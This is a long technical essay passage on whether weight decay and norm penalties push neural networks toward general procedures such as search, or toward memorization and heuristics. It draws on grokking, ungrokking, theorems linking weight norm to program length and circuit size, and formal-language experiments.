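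The memorizing networks' norms varied much more between runs than the generalizing networks' did, and at the extremes some memorizing networks were more efficient. Random labels are also an imperfect stand-in for memorized sums. Since a + b equals b + a, a network memorizing sums can store one answer for both orders, which it can't do with random labels. The difference is probably small near the critical dataset size, because with 1,500 training pairs, fewer than one in eight also appears in the reverse order.

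Varma and colleagues also tested a prediction that they believe nobody had made before. If a network that has grokked continues training on a dataset below the critical size, memorizing becomes the more efficient option again, and the network should go back to it. They called this ungrokking. They first trained networks to perfect accuracy on all 12,769 pairs, then trained them further on a small subset. The networks kept their perfect accuracy on the subset, but for small enough subsets their accuracy on the remaining pairs fell almost to zero. This change was sharp when plotted against subset size, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. Nine other tasks, involving modular arithmetic or the composition of permutations, also showed ungrokking, and in most of them the transition point did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

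Ungrokking is strong evidence for the account. Networks often lose old skills when they train on new data, but these networks lost an exact algorithm while training on a subset of their original data. The algorithm still worked on every training example. An explanation based only on the difficulty of finding a general algorithm would not predict this loss, because the networks had already learned one.

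The evidence from semi-grokking is weaker. Near the critical dataset size, the formula allows a stable mixture of the two circuits if κ is below 2, which should give middling test accuracy after a long delay. Such runs are hard to produce because grokking time rises faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks, and the critical size varies with the random seed. Varma and colleagues ran ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. Of the 200 runs, at least 6 clearly ended in semi-grokking, and one example finished at 83% test accuracy. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of steps before generalizing fully. One, with 1,532 examples, stayed at about 55% for ten million steps, until its norm dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent had found a more efficient version of the generalizing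 circuit, but they did not examine the network's internals to check. Semi-grokking does happen, but the theory did not strictly require it, and 6 runs out of 200 are little evidence of how stable the mixtures are.

The two experiments also give different critical dataset sizes. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 examples ended at roughly 70% test accuracy, while networks that had first learned the full task kept about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues concede that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting point and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds. They also report that, on small datasets, networks that started from the generalizing solution reached a lower training loss than networks trained from scratch. The networks trained from scratch had therefore stopped at worse solutions, as can happen in the κ = 3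 example. Weight decay made the generalizing circuit the better solution at these sizes, but gradient descent did not reliably reach it.

### Fit first, shrink later

Circuit efficiency concerns where training should end up, while a separate body of theory describes how it gets there. Suppose a model has two parameters, w₁ and w₂, and fits its data perfectly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 2. Starting from (3, 1), gradient descent without weight decay goes straight to the nearest solution, (2, 0), which has a squared norm of 4. Every other point on the line fits equally well, so the data loss has no gradient along the line. Adding weight decay with a small constant λ shrinks the difference between the parameters in proportion to e^(−λt), where t is training time, until they settle very near (1, 1), with a squared norm of 2. If λ is 0.001, the model fits the data within a few units of time, but the difference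 takes about 700 units to halve.

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) prove in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* that, for a broad class of smooth losses, training has two phases as the weight decay strength λ approaches zero. In the first, fast phase, the parameters follow the path they would have taken without weight decay until they reach a connected set of solutions that fit equally well. At a time of order 1/λ, they start to drift within that set, always in the direction that lowers the norm fastest without worsening the fit.

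In one experiment, a model had to fill in a 20-by-20 table of numbers after seeing half of the entries. The full table had rank 3, meaning that three underlying patterns generated all of its entries. The model fitted the visible entries at around time 1 but got the hidden ones wrong. From about time 100, all but three of the model's own patterns began to fade, and by about time 10,000 it had recovered the true table.

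An earlier measurement on modular addition agrees with this timing. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 and found that the number of steps to generalize was inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay, across roughly two orders of magnitude. Together with the ungrokking results, this suggests that the strength of weight decay sets how fast the network leaves the memorizing solution, while the amount of data determines whether it leaves at all.

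The theorem doesn't cover classification with cross-entropy when the network can fit every example, because without weight decay the logits and parameters would grow forever and never reach a set of solutions. The modular-addition runs are in this situation, so the two-phase picture describes them well but isn't proven for them. The theorem shows only that the drift ends where no small move lowers the norm further, which may not be the smallest norm available. This is compatible with the dependence on starting points that Varma and colleagues observed. The theorem also doesn't imply that test accuracy improves. Boursier and colleagues argue that it often does because smaller norms tend to go with better generalization, but other work has to establish that correlation.

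### Grokking without weight decay

Networks sometimes grok without weight decay, as the original paper on grokking reported. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation, but argue that it makes the explanation incomplete rather than wrong. They speculate that at least one other influence, such as a built-in tendency of gradient descent, also favors the generalizing circuit and adds to the effect of weight decay. This would explain why grokking takes longer with weaker weight decay but still happens with none.

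In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues suggest that the influences may have the weight norm in common. They argue that solutions that generalize have moderate weight norms, whereas a network can memorize at any norm above a certain level. A network that starts with large weights therefore memorizes first and generalizes only after its weights shrink. They trained a small network to imitate another one and varied the size of its starting weights. At twice the standard size, the network never generalized without weight decay, generalized late with a little, and generalized quickly with a lot. At half the standard size, it generalized quickly in every case. In a transformer learning modular addition, holding the norm fixed at a small value removed nearly all of the delay before generalization. When they trained a network with unusually large starting weights to predict a property of molecules, its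 test loss dropped late even without weight decay, so something else must have been acting as a regularizer. Varma and colleagues interpret large starting weights as one way to make the generalizing circuit slow to learn, and they think something else makes it slow in modular arithmetic.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) poses a more direct challenge, attributing the failure to grok without weight decay to rounding errors. Once a network fits its training data, gradient descent mostly scales up all the logits, which lowers the loss without changing any answer. In the usual 32-bit precision, adding anything below about one ten-millionth to 1 leaves it at 1. When the correct logit is about 16 ahead of the others, the wrong answers' terms are therefore lost from the softmax sum, and the computed loss and the gradient for the correct answer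 both become zero. The network stops learning, sometimes before it has made any progress on the test data.

Prieto and colleagues tested this by replacing the exponential in softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits, which keeps the terms from vanishing. With this change, networks grokked without weight decay on three standard tasks, including modular arithmetic with 40% of the pairs, where the same networks had been stuck at chance. Their weight norms rose substantially during grokking. In a second experiment, the researchers removed the part of each gradient that points along the current weights. These networks generalized without the usual delay, and with one optimizer they reached perfect test accuracy within 400 steps. The researchers think weight decay helps mainly because it counteracts the useless scaling and prevents the rounding errors.

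These results show that grokking requires neither weight decay nor a falling norm. They are weaker evidence against the idea of circuit efficiency, because efficiency is the ratio of logits to norm, and it can improve while the norm rises if the logits rise faster. Both papers cite a theorem by Lyu and Li that, for a broad class of networks, gradient descent on cross-entropy keeps increasing the gap between correct and incorrect logits relative to the norm, even after the network fits every example. Gradient descent alone may therefore drift toward efficient circuits until rounding errors stop it, which closely resembles the additional influence that Varma and colleagues had guessed at. Rounding errors also don't easily explain ungrokking, because weight decay was on throughout those runs and only the number of examples changed. Most likely, weight decay both limits rounding errors and shifts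 the balance between circuits in these experiments.

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, found that other penalties can produce grokking just as weight decay does. They trained a network on addition modulo 97, replacing the squared Euclidean norm with either the L1 norm or the nuclear norm. The L1 norm is the sum of the parameters' absolute values and favors solutions with many zeros, while the nuclear norm favors low-rank matrices. Both penalties produced grokking, and the delay before generalization grew as the product of the learning rate and the penalty strength got smaller. Under the L1 penalty, the Euclidean norm increased while the network generalized.

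They also found problems on which weight decay fails. In one, the task was to recover a list of 100 numbers, only 5 of them nonzero, from 30 measurements. Training with an L1 penalty recovered the list after a long delay. Training with weight decay could not, because the solution with the smallest squared norm spreads its values over many entries. The test error still changed abruptly late in training, which could look like grokking on a graph, but training never reached the right answer. A penalty thus leads to generalization only if the solution that generalizes also has a low penalty.

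The table-completion experiment shows how much this depends on the way a model uses its parameters. Boursier and colleagues recovered the missing entries with ordinary weight decay because their model stored the table as a product of two matrices. Notsawo and colleagues show that weight decay cannot do this when a model stores the entries directly, because the penalty on each missing entry is smallest when the entry is zero. Both models can represent the same table, but in the factored model weight decay favors low-rank tables, because the smallest total squared norm of two factors is twice the nuclear norm of their product.

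## Does a small weight norm mean a short program or a small circuit?

The table-completion experiments show that the functions weight decay favors depend on how the architecture turns parameters into outputs. For search, the most important architectural feature is whether the network can repeat a step using the same weights.

If a network can reuse the same weights at every step, a short program might need only a small norm, however long it runs. Otherwise, each step needs new weights, so the norm should grow with the number of operations, as the size of a Boolean circuit does, and a long search would need a large norm.

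### New weights for every round

Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) argued in *Inductive biases stick around* that simplicity continues to matter as networks grow. He drew on double descent, in which error on new data falls as networks get larger, rises around the size at which they can just fit the training examples, and then falls again. Among networks that fit their training data perfectly, larger ones often do better on new data, and Hubinger inferred that training finds simpler solutions in them. Since he regards mesa-optimizers as simple, compressed policies, he thought the compression argument would still apply to very large networks. Double descent also happens without an explicit penalty, so the preference for simplicity he described comes from the architecture and gradient descent, and weight decay may add to it.

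A commenter on the post granted that optimization algorithms are simple in that they repeat one cycle many times, but doubted that this kind of simplicity helps inside a network. A basic feedforward network uses each weight once per input, so it needs a separate set of weights for each round of a loop, even if every round does the same thing. Transformers reuse weights somewhat more, because each layer applies the same weights to every token (a piece of the input text). But a layer processes all the tokens in parallel and never feeds its output back through its own weights, so each further step needs another layer. The commenter made an exception for recurrent networks, which do pass their output back through the same weights. In the terms used here, recurrent networks are looped and ordinary transformers are unrolled.

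The commenter's second argument concerns how training finds a loop. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to its own effect on the loss, so every layer that performs a round of the loop has to arrive at that computation independently. An unfinished essay, *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, compares this with how genes work. A gene acts repeatedly during a lifetime, so a single mutation can introduce a structure that runs as a loop. The essay argues that it would take a big coincidence for gradient descent to build the same routine at many depths of a network. In the discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, one participant similarly observed that evolution can accept a mutation that leads to ten million serial operations if they use little energy, whereas current deep learning architectures favor shallow circuits with few serial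 operations.

The argument from coincidence is the weaker of the two. In many search procedures each round improves the answer a little, so a layer that performs one round can lower the loss before any other layer does the same. The essay's author temporarily gave up the thesis after reading that simplified transformers can learn a variant of gradient descent, but later decided the result was too special a case to refute it. The argument from weight norm holds however training proceeds. If gradient descent built 50 copies of a search step, weight decay would act on the weights of all 50.

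### What a maze solver costs

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that storing one maze route adds 1 unit to a network's squared norm, and that one step of a path search, which extends all partial paths in parallel, adds 200. The mazes take 50 steps to solve. Search then adds 200 units in a looped network, which reuses one copy of the step, and 10,000 in an unrolled network, which needs 50 copies. A table of N routes adds N units in either network. Search therefore adds less than the table when there are more than 200 training mazes in the looped network, but the unrolled network needs more than 10,000.

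A network could also use heuristics. Suppose a set of stored rules takes 100 units and finds the right route in 90% of mazes. The network can store the routes for the remaining 10% and fit all N training mazes using 100 + N/10 units.

| Training mazes | Table | Rules plus stored exceptions | Search, looped | Search, unrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 110 | 200 | 10,000 |
| 500 | 500 | 150 | 200 | 10,000 |
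| 5,000 | 5,000 | 600 | 200 | 10,000 |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 5,100 | 200 | 10,000 |
| 200,000 | 200,000 | 20,100 | 200 | 10,000 |

The rules need a smaller weight norm than the table from about 110 mazes. Search needs a smaller norm than the rules above 1,000 mazes in the looped network, but only above 99,000 in the unrolled network, almost ten times the number at which its norm falls below the table's. In the unrolled network, weight decay therefore favors heuristics between about 110 and 99,000 mazes.

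All the solutions in the table fit every training maze, but under weight decay a solution that gets some mazes wrong can have a lower total loss. Suppose the data loss is the share of training mazes the network gets wrong, and each unit of norm adds λ to the total loss. The rules without any stored exceptions have a total loss of 0.1 + 100λ, and an unrolled search has 10,000λ. Once λ exceeds about 0.00001, the rules have the lower total loss, however much training data there is. A looped search has a total loss of only 200λ, so λ would have to exceed 0.001 before the rules did better. Varma and colleagues predicted that the strength of weight decay would not affect which circuit wins, but their prediction assumes that both circuits fit the training data. When the lower-norm solution gets some training mazes wrong, stronger weight decay can prevent an unrolled network from learning search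 at all.

John Wentworth pictures search as a procedure guided by a few heuristics, and the effect of that guidance on the norm also depends on the kind of network. Suppose the rules reduce the search from 50 steps to 10. In an unrolled network, guided search then takes 100 + 10 × 200, or 2,100 units. This is less than the rules plus stored exceptions take when there are more than 20,000 mazes, whereas the threshold for unguided search is 99,000. In a looped network, guided search takes 300 units and unguided search takes 200, so a small norm doesn't favor storing the rules, although a limit on running time still could.

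A looped network reuses the same weights at each step, which lowers the weight penalty for every procedure that repeats a step. If a step of dead-end filling adds 100 units to the penalty, because a cell only has to count its open neighbors, the whole procedure adds 100 units in the looped network and 5,000 in the unrolled one. On loop-free mazes, it does everything the search does with half the penalty, so weight decay would favor it over search in both networks.

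The figure of 200 units for a search step already assumes some weight sharing. A transformer can give each cell of the maze its own position in the input and apply one rule to all of them. A network that shared no weights would need a separate copy of the rule for each of the 81 cells in a 9-by-9 maze, and a 50-step search would take 810,000 units. A transformer can therefore examine many candidates in parallel with few units, but each further sequential step adds 200 more unless the network loops over the same weights. If larger mazes need 200 steps, unrolled search takes 40,000 units, while looped search still takes 200.

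### Looped networks and short programs

The maze example assumes that a search step has a fixed price and that the price buys any number of repetitions. For looped networks, Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves something much more general. The network in the theorem is a single transformer block that processes its own output again and again. After each round its workspace grows by one position, and the network decides for itself when to output symbols and when to stop. Every weight must be a multiple of a fixed smallest size δ, such as 0.1, and no weight may exceed a fixed maximum. Musat's theorem states that, for any function f that a program can compute on every input,

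minimum of ‖θ‖²/δ² over networks that compute f ~ K(f)/log₂ K(f),

where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f and "~" means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. Since the smallest nonzero weight has a square of δ², the left side measures the norm in units of the smallest possible weight. The theorem also holds for the sum of absolute values and for higher powers, with δ raised to the same power.

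Musat shows that the norm cannot be much lower than this by turning a network into a program. Every nonzero weight adds at least δ² to the squared norm, so a network with a small norm has few nonzero weights. If it has k of them, at most roughly k neurons have a nonzero incoming weight, and the rest can be deleted. Listing the nonzero weights then takes about log₂ k bits for each one's position and a few more for its value. This list and a fixed routine that simulates the transformer together form a program for f of roughly k log₂ k bits. No program for f is shorter than K(f), so k must be at least about K(f)/log₂ K(f).

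To show that a network can have a norm this low, Musat turns a program into a network. The network stores the program's bits as the pattern of zero and nonzero weights in a large, mostly zero matrix. A small reader circuit keeps track of a row and a column, and on each round it copies one entry of the matrix into the workspace. Once the whole program is copied, a fixed interpreter runs it on the input, using weights that imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. As the program gets longer, the reader and interpreter account for a smaller share of the norm.

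If a function's shortest program is a million bits long, log₂ K(f) is about 20, so the formula gives about 50,000 weights of the smallest size. Each weight accounts for about 20 bits, far more than its value could hold, because most of the information is in its position, and specifying one position among a million takes 20 bits.

The formula is accurate only for enormous programs. For a program of a million bits, the matrix in Musat's proof has about 375,000 nonzero weights, seven and a half times as many as the formula gives. The reader has up to about 22,700 more weights, each of size 1. If δ is 0.1, each of these adds as much to the squared norm as 100 of the smallest weights, so the reader can add six times as much as the program it reads. A more careful construction would surely do better at this size. Even for a program of 10³⁰ bits, though, the matrix in the proof would have about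 36% more nonzero weights than the formula gives.

Running time doesn't appear in the formula. A search that runs for a million rounds has the same norm as the same program stopped after ten, and even bogosort would have a small norm. Vendrov's case against learned search in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* assumed a fixed amount of computation and no strong pressure on description length. Musat's networks can run for any length of time, and their smallest norm tracks the length of the shortest program. Vendrov had called the relation between norm and Kolmogorov complexity a crux, and for such networks the theorem provides much of the mathematics he asked for and supports the compression argument.

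Musat then considers what training with a norm penalty would find if it always reached the best solution, meaning the function that minimizes the loss plus the penalty. A function's total length is the number of bits needed to write it down and then correct its errors on the training data. With a suitable penalty strength, the ratio of the best solution's total length to the shortest possible total length approaches 1 as tasks get more complex. That strength grows with the logarithm of the shortest total length, so an experimenter would need a rough estimate of that length in advance.

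The theorem's guarantee is about a ratio, so it doesn't determine whether the network would use search or dead-end filling if their lengths are close. For example, if the best solution takes a million bits in total, one that takes a thousand more is only 0.1% longer.

### From the smallest norm to a trained network

Musat's theorem describes the smallest-norm network that computes a function, and Musat notes that it does not cover training dynamics. The network in the proof also looks very hard to train. It holds a program in coded form, and moving one nonzero weight to another place in the matrix would usually turn it into a different program, so there is no obvious path of small improvements for gradient descent to follow. No algorithm can find the shortest program in every case, so no training method could always reach the minimum. The paper is a preprint, and Musat reports using AI tools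 extensively to construct the proofs and checking the results.

The argument depends heavily on requiring every weight to be a multiple of δ. Without this requirement, a single weight with unlimited decimal places could store an entire program. The requirement also limits how far a network can lower its squared norm by spreading a quantity over many tiny weights. Such spreading is why weight decay failed when Notsawo and colleagues used it to recover a list with few nonzero entries. Real hardware also stores weights at fixed precision, as Musat argues, but floating-point numbers are much closer together near zero than elsewhere. In 32-bit precision, a nonzero weight can be as small as 10⁻³⁸ and add almost nothing to the norm. The link between a small norm and few nonzero weights is therefore much weaker in ordinary training.

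If short programs also fill more of parameter space, as Wentworth's argument suggests, training might land on them even without finding the minimum. Musat examined this for a looped network whose weights are all chosen independently at random, as the network grows without limit. If the expected number of nonzero weights also grows without limit, the chance of getting a network with a small norm falls to zero. If that number stays finite, almost no network ever outputs a symbol or stops. To do either, a network needs some internal quantity with a nonzero weight leading into it and another leading from it to the output, and a few nonzero weights scattered over a huge network almost never line up this way. With an average of 100 nonzero weights among a million, the chance that the network ever outputs a symbol or stops, on any input, is at most 2% by Musat's bound.

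These negative results are partial. Musat leaves open whether networks drawn from the family with unlimited nonzero weights tend to compute functions with short programs despite their large norm. Musat also notes that earlier research on networks without loops found positive results linking random weights to simplicity. The result does show that a network with the smallest possible norm can be a short program while random looped networks, as a population, need not resemble short programs, so Wentworth's volume argument would need separate support.

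The theorem also applies only to networks that can run any program given enough time and workspace. An ordinary transformer that answers in one pass cannot do this because it has a fixed number of layers. A transformer that writes out its reasoning and reads it back does have a loop, but of a different kind. Musat expects the result to hold for most looped designs and notes that they are becoming more common.

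### Unrolled networks and small circuits

For networks with separate weights at each step, the closest result is about circuits. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2026) studies residual networks (ResNets), in which each layer adds its output to a running total. The functions they compute take and return real numbers, which a Boolean circuit can only approximate, so Jacot asks how many AND, OR and NOT gates a circuit needs to come within an error ε. For hard functions the number rises steeply as ε shrinks. A function has a rate of 3 if cutting the error to a tenth takes 1,000 (10³) times as many gates.

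The measure of network complexity in Jacot's theorem is not the norm that weight decay penalizes. In its simplest form it is

R(θ) = Σ |θᵢ| × (how strongly the output responds to θᵢ).

Under this measure, a weight of 3 contributes 6 if the output moves twice as much as the weight does, and almost nothing if the output hardly depends on it. It contributes 9 to the squared norm in both cases. The rigorous version is more complicated, but it is also a sum of absolute values in which weights count for more when the output depends on them more.

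This measure tracks circuit size because the smaller it is, the more of a network one can delete. Jacot argues informally that one can remove connections at random, keeping important ones more often, and scale up the rest to compensate. About R²/ε² connections are then enough to stay within an error of ε. If R is 10 and ε is 0.1, 10,000 connections suffice, whether the original network had a million or a billion. The resulting sparse network is easy to turn into a small circuit. In the other direction, Jacot turns a circuit into a ResNet by replacing AND with the minimum of two numbers, OR with the maximum and NOT with a change of sign, each of which takes a few neurons.

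Converting a circuit to a network and back can square the number of gates in the worst case. Jacot therefore concludes that minimizing the measure guarantees only a circuit no larger than the square of the smallest one, apart from some smaller factors. If the units in the maze example were gates, the smallest unrolled solution for 5,000 training mazes would be the rules plus stored exceptions, at 600 gates. The guarantee would allow anything up to about 360,000 gates, including the 10,000-gate search. Jacot suspects that the squaring affects only unusual functions whose best circuits have very irregular intermediate steps, and for one broad class of well-behaved functions he can guarantee a much smaller increase in size.

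Search seems likely to do badly on this measure, for a reason Jacot gives. He compares the smallest circuit that fits the data with the ideal of the shortest program that fits them. Roughly, the circuit falls short of that ideal on tasks where the solution runs for much longer than it takes to write down, such as a long path search. Circuit size doesn't reflect how short a loop is to write, so under this measure the compression argument can't count that brevity in favor of search.

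Jacot's circuit-to-network bound is also larger for sequential circuits than for parallel ones with the same number of gates. In the bound, 10,000 gates in a single layer count as 10,000, while the same gates in 100 layers of 100 count as 100,000. He thinks this is probably an artifact of the proof or of how he defined the measure, so it is weak evidence that networks prefer parallel solutions. The measure is also larger for functions that change abruptly, even when a small circuit can compute them. That might count against search, because a small change in the input can change which candidate is best, even though the best score would change smoothly.

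Jacot's larger aim is to explain why training finds small circuits. No known method for finding the smallest circuit does much better than trying everything. But for functions with a rate above 2, he proves that a sum of functions with small circuits also has a reasonably small circuit. This makes the set of such functions nearly convex, which loosely means that it has no misleading dips where a step-by-step method could get stuck. This property applies to functions, whereas gradient descent moves through parameters, and Jacot says that nothing has yet been proved about training. He expects the main difficulty to be showing that gradient descent escapes saddle points, where the slope is zero although lower points lie nearby.

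### The plain squared norm

Developers mostly train unrolled networks with ordinary weight decay. Neither theorem covers that case, but part of Jacot's argument still applies. The ResNet he builds from a circuit has a number of nonzero weights proportional to the number of gates, and no weight exceeds a fixed size. Its squared norm is therefore at most proportional to the number of gates, so a function with a small circuit also has a small norm cost.

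A small squared norm doesn't imply a small circuit, because very small weights add little to the norm. A hundred weights of 0.01 add up to 1, but their squares add up to only 0.01. A network with many such weights could have a small squared norm and still be hard to prune into a small circuit. Jacot chose his weighted measure partly to avoid problems like this.

For very deep networks in which every neuron connects to all neurons in the next layer, Jacot reports that the squared norm mainly tracks a version of rank for nonlinear functions. This rank is roughly the smallest number of quantities that can carry everything the network needs. A function that reduces its input to two numbers and then does something complicated with them has a rank of 2, however large its circuit. A search that carries many partial paths from layer to layer could therefore need a large norm for a reason unrelated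 to its running time, while rules that depend on a few features of the maze would need only a small one.

Very shallow networks may favor heuristics more directly. Musat cites a proof by Mingard and colleagues that, for two-layer networks whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1, complexity corresponds to the size of a formula in disjunctive normal form. Such a formula is a list of conditions joined by "or", such as "turn left if the exit is to the left and the left corridor is open, or if the other corridors are blocked". This is close to a list of stored rules, so preferring small formulas means preferring shorter lists of rules.

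Another commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* had suggested in effect that the word "simple" obscured such differences. In machine learning, people usually use it to mean either that a function is smooth or that it has a short description, but a function can have a short description without being smooth, as a tall square wave does. The commenter held that an L2 penalty makes a model smoother without shortening its description, whereas quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits) shortens the description without making the model smoother. Musat's theorem fits this view well, because it obtains short descriptions from a small norm only after restricting the weights to a grid, which is a form of quantization.

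The same commenter pointed out that even if training did prefer compressible functions, this would not show that it prefers mesa-optimizers, because many other functions are compressible too. Dead-end filling has a short program and a smaller circuit than path search, so both theorems are compatible with a network that always learns dead-end filling on loop-free mazes and never learns to search.

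## Does weight decay favor the general procedure beyond modular arithmetic?

Modular addition suits weight decay unusually well because every training pair has one correct answer, there are few possible pairs, and a formula with a small norm gets them all right. Researchers have also varied the weight penalty, or shared weights between layers, on tasks that lack some of these features. These tasks were predicting strings from formal languages, labeling images and combining stored facts, and the results were mixed. On formal languages, weight decay even pushed networks away from exact procedures they already had.

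### Starting from an exact solution

A formal language is a set of strings that follow a rule. The language aⁿbⁿ contains every string made of a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's, such as aaabbb but not aabbb. The language Dyck-1 contains the strings of correctly matched brackets, such as (()()). A network that reads these strings one symbol at a time and predicts the next symbol could store the most common strings, which are short. It could also count the unmatched a's or opening brackets, which is an exact algorithm that works at any length but is not a search.

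In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started with recurrent networks that already solved six such languages exactly, some built by hand and others taken from earlier searches. They then optimized the networks to lower the data loss plus a penalty. If a penalty favors the exact procedure, the network should keep it or find a simpler equivalent.

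One of the penalties was the squared norm, or L2 penalty. Another was description length, the number of bits needed to write out the network plus the number needed to encode the training data using the network's predictions. The second number is the cross-entropy loss measured in bits. For example, a symbol to which the network gives a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits.

Writing out the network means listing its units, connections and weights, with each weight as a fraction. The sign takes one bit. The numerator and denominator each take 2d + 1 bits, where d is the number of binary digits: d ones to mark the length, a zero to end them, and the digits themselves. A weight of 0.1, or 1/10, therefore takes 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 bits, while 0.02234, or 1117/50,000, takes 1 + 23 + 33 = 57. But the L2 penalty is about 20 times larger for 0.1, because it is proportional to the square of the weight.

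Description length changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot lower it. Abudy and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of networks, changes them at random and discards those that do worse on the training objective. In the main experiment, the algorithm could add and remove units and connections as well as change weights. The table shows the networks it selected. The test gap is the percentage by which a network's loss on a large set of test strings exceeds the lowest possible loss.

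| Language | Exact network | Description-length penalty | L2 penalty | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 bits | 139 bits, gap 0.1% | 600 bits, gap 11.4% | gap 13.0% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 bits | 241 bits, gap 0.0% | 602 bits, gap 3.2% | gap 0.6% |
| Dyck-1 | 113 bits | 113 bits, gap 0.1% | 1,140 bits, gap 10.7% | gap 15.1% |
| Dyck-2 (two kinds of bracket) | 579 bits | 327 bits, gap 2.0% | 2,248 bits, gap 21.3% | gap 12.5% |
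| Nested sums | 967 bits | 431 bits, gap −0.4% | 1,200 bits, gap 1.4% | gap 7.0% |
| Toy English | 870 bits | 414 bits, gap 2.0% | 1,330 bits, gap 21.0% | gap 39.4% |

Under the L2 penalty, the search moved away from the exact solution on every language. On Dyck-1 the network's description length grew tenfold, although the penalty was supposed to keep the network simple. The description-length penalty did much better, but on Dyck-2 it cut 252 bits from the network and worsened the fit by 9 bits, which left the result 2% short of the optimum. The L2 penalty beat no penalty on four of the six languages. That comparison is a little unfair to it, because Abudy and colleagues stopped the unpenalized networks from growing beyond three times the exact network's description length. Each result also comes from a single random seed, so the smaller differences mean little.

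In a second experiment, the genetic algorithm could change only the weights and biases, so the architecture stayed fixed, as it does under ordinary weight decay. The L2 penalty then did little harm on the three languages that require only counting, with gaps of 0.1%, 0.0% and 1.2%. The gaps were still 11.2% for Dyck-2 and 5.1% for nested sums, which need a stack (a memory that returns the latest item first), and 39.3% for toy English, a grammar with nested clauses.

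The third experiment used gradient descent on the counting languages. On Dyck-1 the starting network had a test gap of 0.8%, which grew to 1.0% without a penalty and to 4.4% with the L2 penalty. The L2 penalty also worsened the fit to the training strings by 1.2%, so the network was underfitting, whereas the genetic algorithm's L2 networks had overfitted. The description length of the Dyck-1 network rose from 148 bits to 4,874 with the L2 penalty and to 4,876 without a penalty, because any small gradient step turns a round number such as 1 into a long fraction. The increase is therefore not evidence against the L2 penalty.

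### Why exact counting loses

One possible explanation for the conflict with modular addition is that the L2 penalty ignores the precision of the weights. On aⁿbⁿ, the L2 network in the table had a squared norm of 2.9, against 15 for the exact network, but it took more than four times as many bits to write down because it used many small, precise weights instead of a few round ones. Musat's theorem linking small norms to short programs excludes such networks by requiring every weight to be a multiple of a fixed size, and these results suggest that the requirement matters in practice.

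Precision can't be the whole explanation, because on Dyck-1 the L2 network had a larger norm than the exact one, 24.7 against 15. The search chose it because it fitted the training strings better, by 65 bits. In any random sample of 500 bracket strings, some patterns turn up more often than the grammar predicts, and a network that matches these chance patterns gets a lower training loss than one that matches the grammar. Modular addition has no such chance patterns, so a memorizing network cannot fit the training pairs any better than the formula does.

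The circuit-efficiency argument compares solutions that fit equally well, so it doesn't apply when the exact solution fits worse. In the Dyck-1 case, the exact network would have a lower regularized loss than its rival only if the L2 penalty exceeded about 6.7 bits per unit of squared norm. For aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, nested sums and toy English, the rival had both a lower norm and a lower training loss, so no penalty strength would favor the exact network.

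The training data can also be too limited to distinguish an exact procedure from an approximate one. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, trained LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control how much of their memory they keep at each step, on aⁿbⁿ with 3,360 combinations of settings. The best network had seen strings only up to n = 21 and handled every string up to n = 72, but then began to accept strings with one b too few. Its training loss of 0.358 was almost identical to that of an exact LSTM that they had built by hand.

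More data would hardly have helped. In the grammar, each extra pair of letters has a probability of 0.7, so 1,000 strings reach about n = 20 and a million reach about n = 40. It would take around 200 billion strings to expect even one with n of 73 or more. If there is a critical dataset size for exact counting, it is far beyond what anyone would collect for this task. The trained network worked at more than three times the longest training length, so it had clearly learned something more general than a table. It had learned an approximate counter, which incurred no penalty on the training data.

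The exact LSTM also needed large weights. Gates range from 0 to 1, and an input of 5 gives a gate of 0.993, so a memory with that gate loses 0.7% of its contents per step and about half over 100 steps. Lan and colleagues used weights of 127 and 254 to hold the gates fully open or shut. A weight of 127 has 16,129 times the L2 penalty of a weight of 1, but takes 19 bits to describe instead of 7. With λ at 1, the lowest L2 total in the region around the exact network was about 372,000, against 420 around the best trained network. The exact network had the lower total under description length, 3,920 against 5,880.

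Weights of 127 are larger than the task requires, because in 32-bit arithmetic a gate already rounds to exactly 1 when its input is about 18. Scaling down the whole construction to match would reduce the squared norm of its gates from about 400,000 to about 8,000, still some 20 times the trained network's total. But the large weights seem to be needed for the LSTM's gates and not for counting itself. In the fixed-architecture experiment by Abudy and colleagues, the L2 penalty cut the squared norm of the aⁿbⁿ counter from 15 to 4.4 and left the test gap at 0.1%. A search procedure that has to keep or drop partial answers cleanly over many steps might well need similarly large weights in a gated network.

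Finite samples therefore explain most of the conflict. The L2 penalty does not measure how precisely weights are set, so a network can fit chance patterns in a sample with little added penalty. In some architectures, large weights further disadvantage the exact procedure. These experiments are consistent with the finding that weight decay favors a formula over a table of memorized sums, but they show that it can also favor an approximation over an exact procedure when both fit the training data.

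### Labels in the context or in the weights

Weight decay did more to favor the general procedure when the alternative was memorizing labels. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on handwritten characters from 1,600 classes. Each input contained eight labeled images, then a ninth for the network to label. Three of the eight came from the same class as the ninth, and each class kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore copy the label from the matching images (in-context learning) or memorize the label of every class (in-weights learning).

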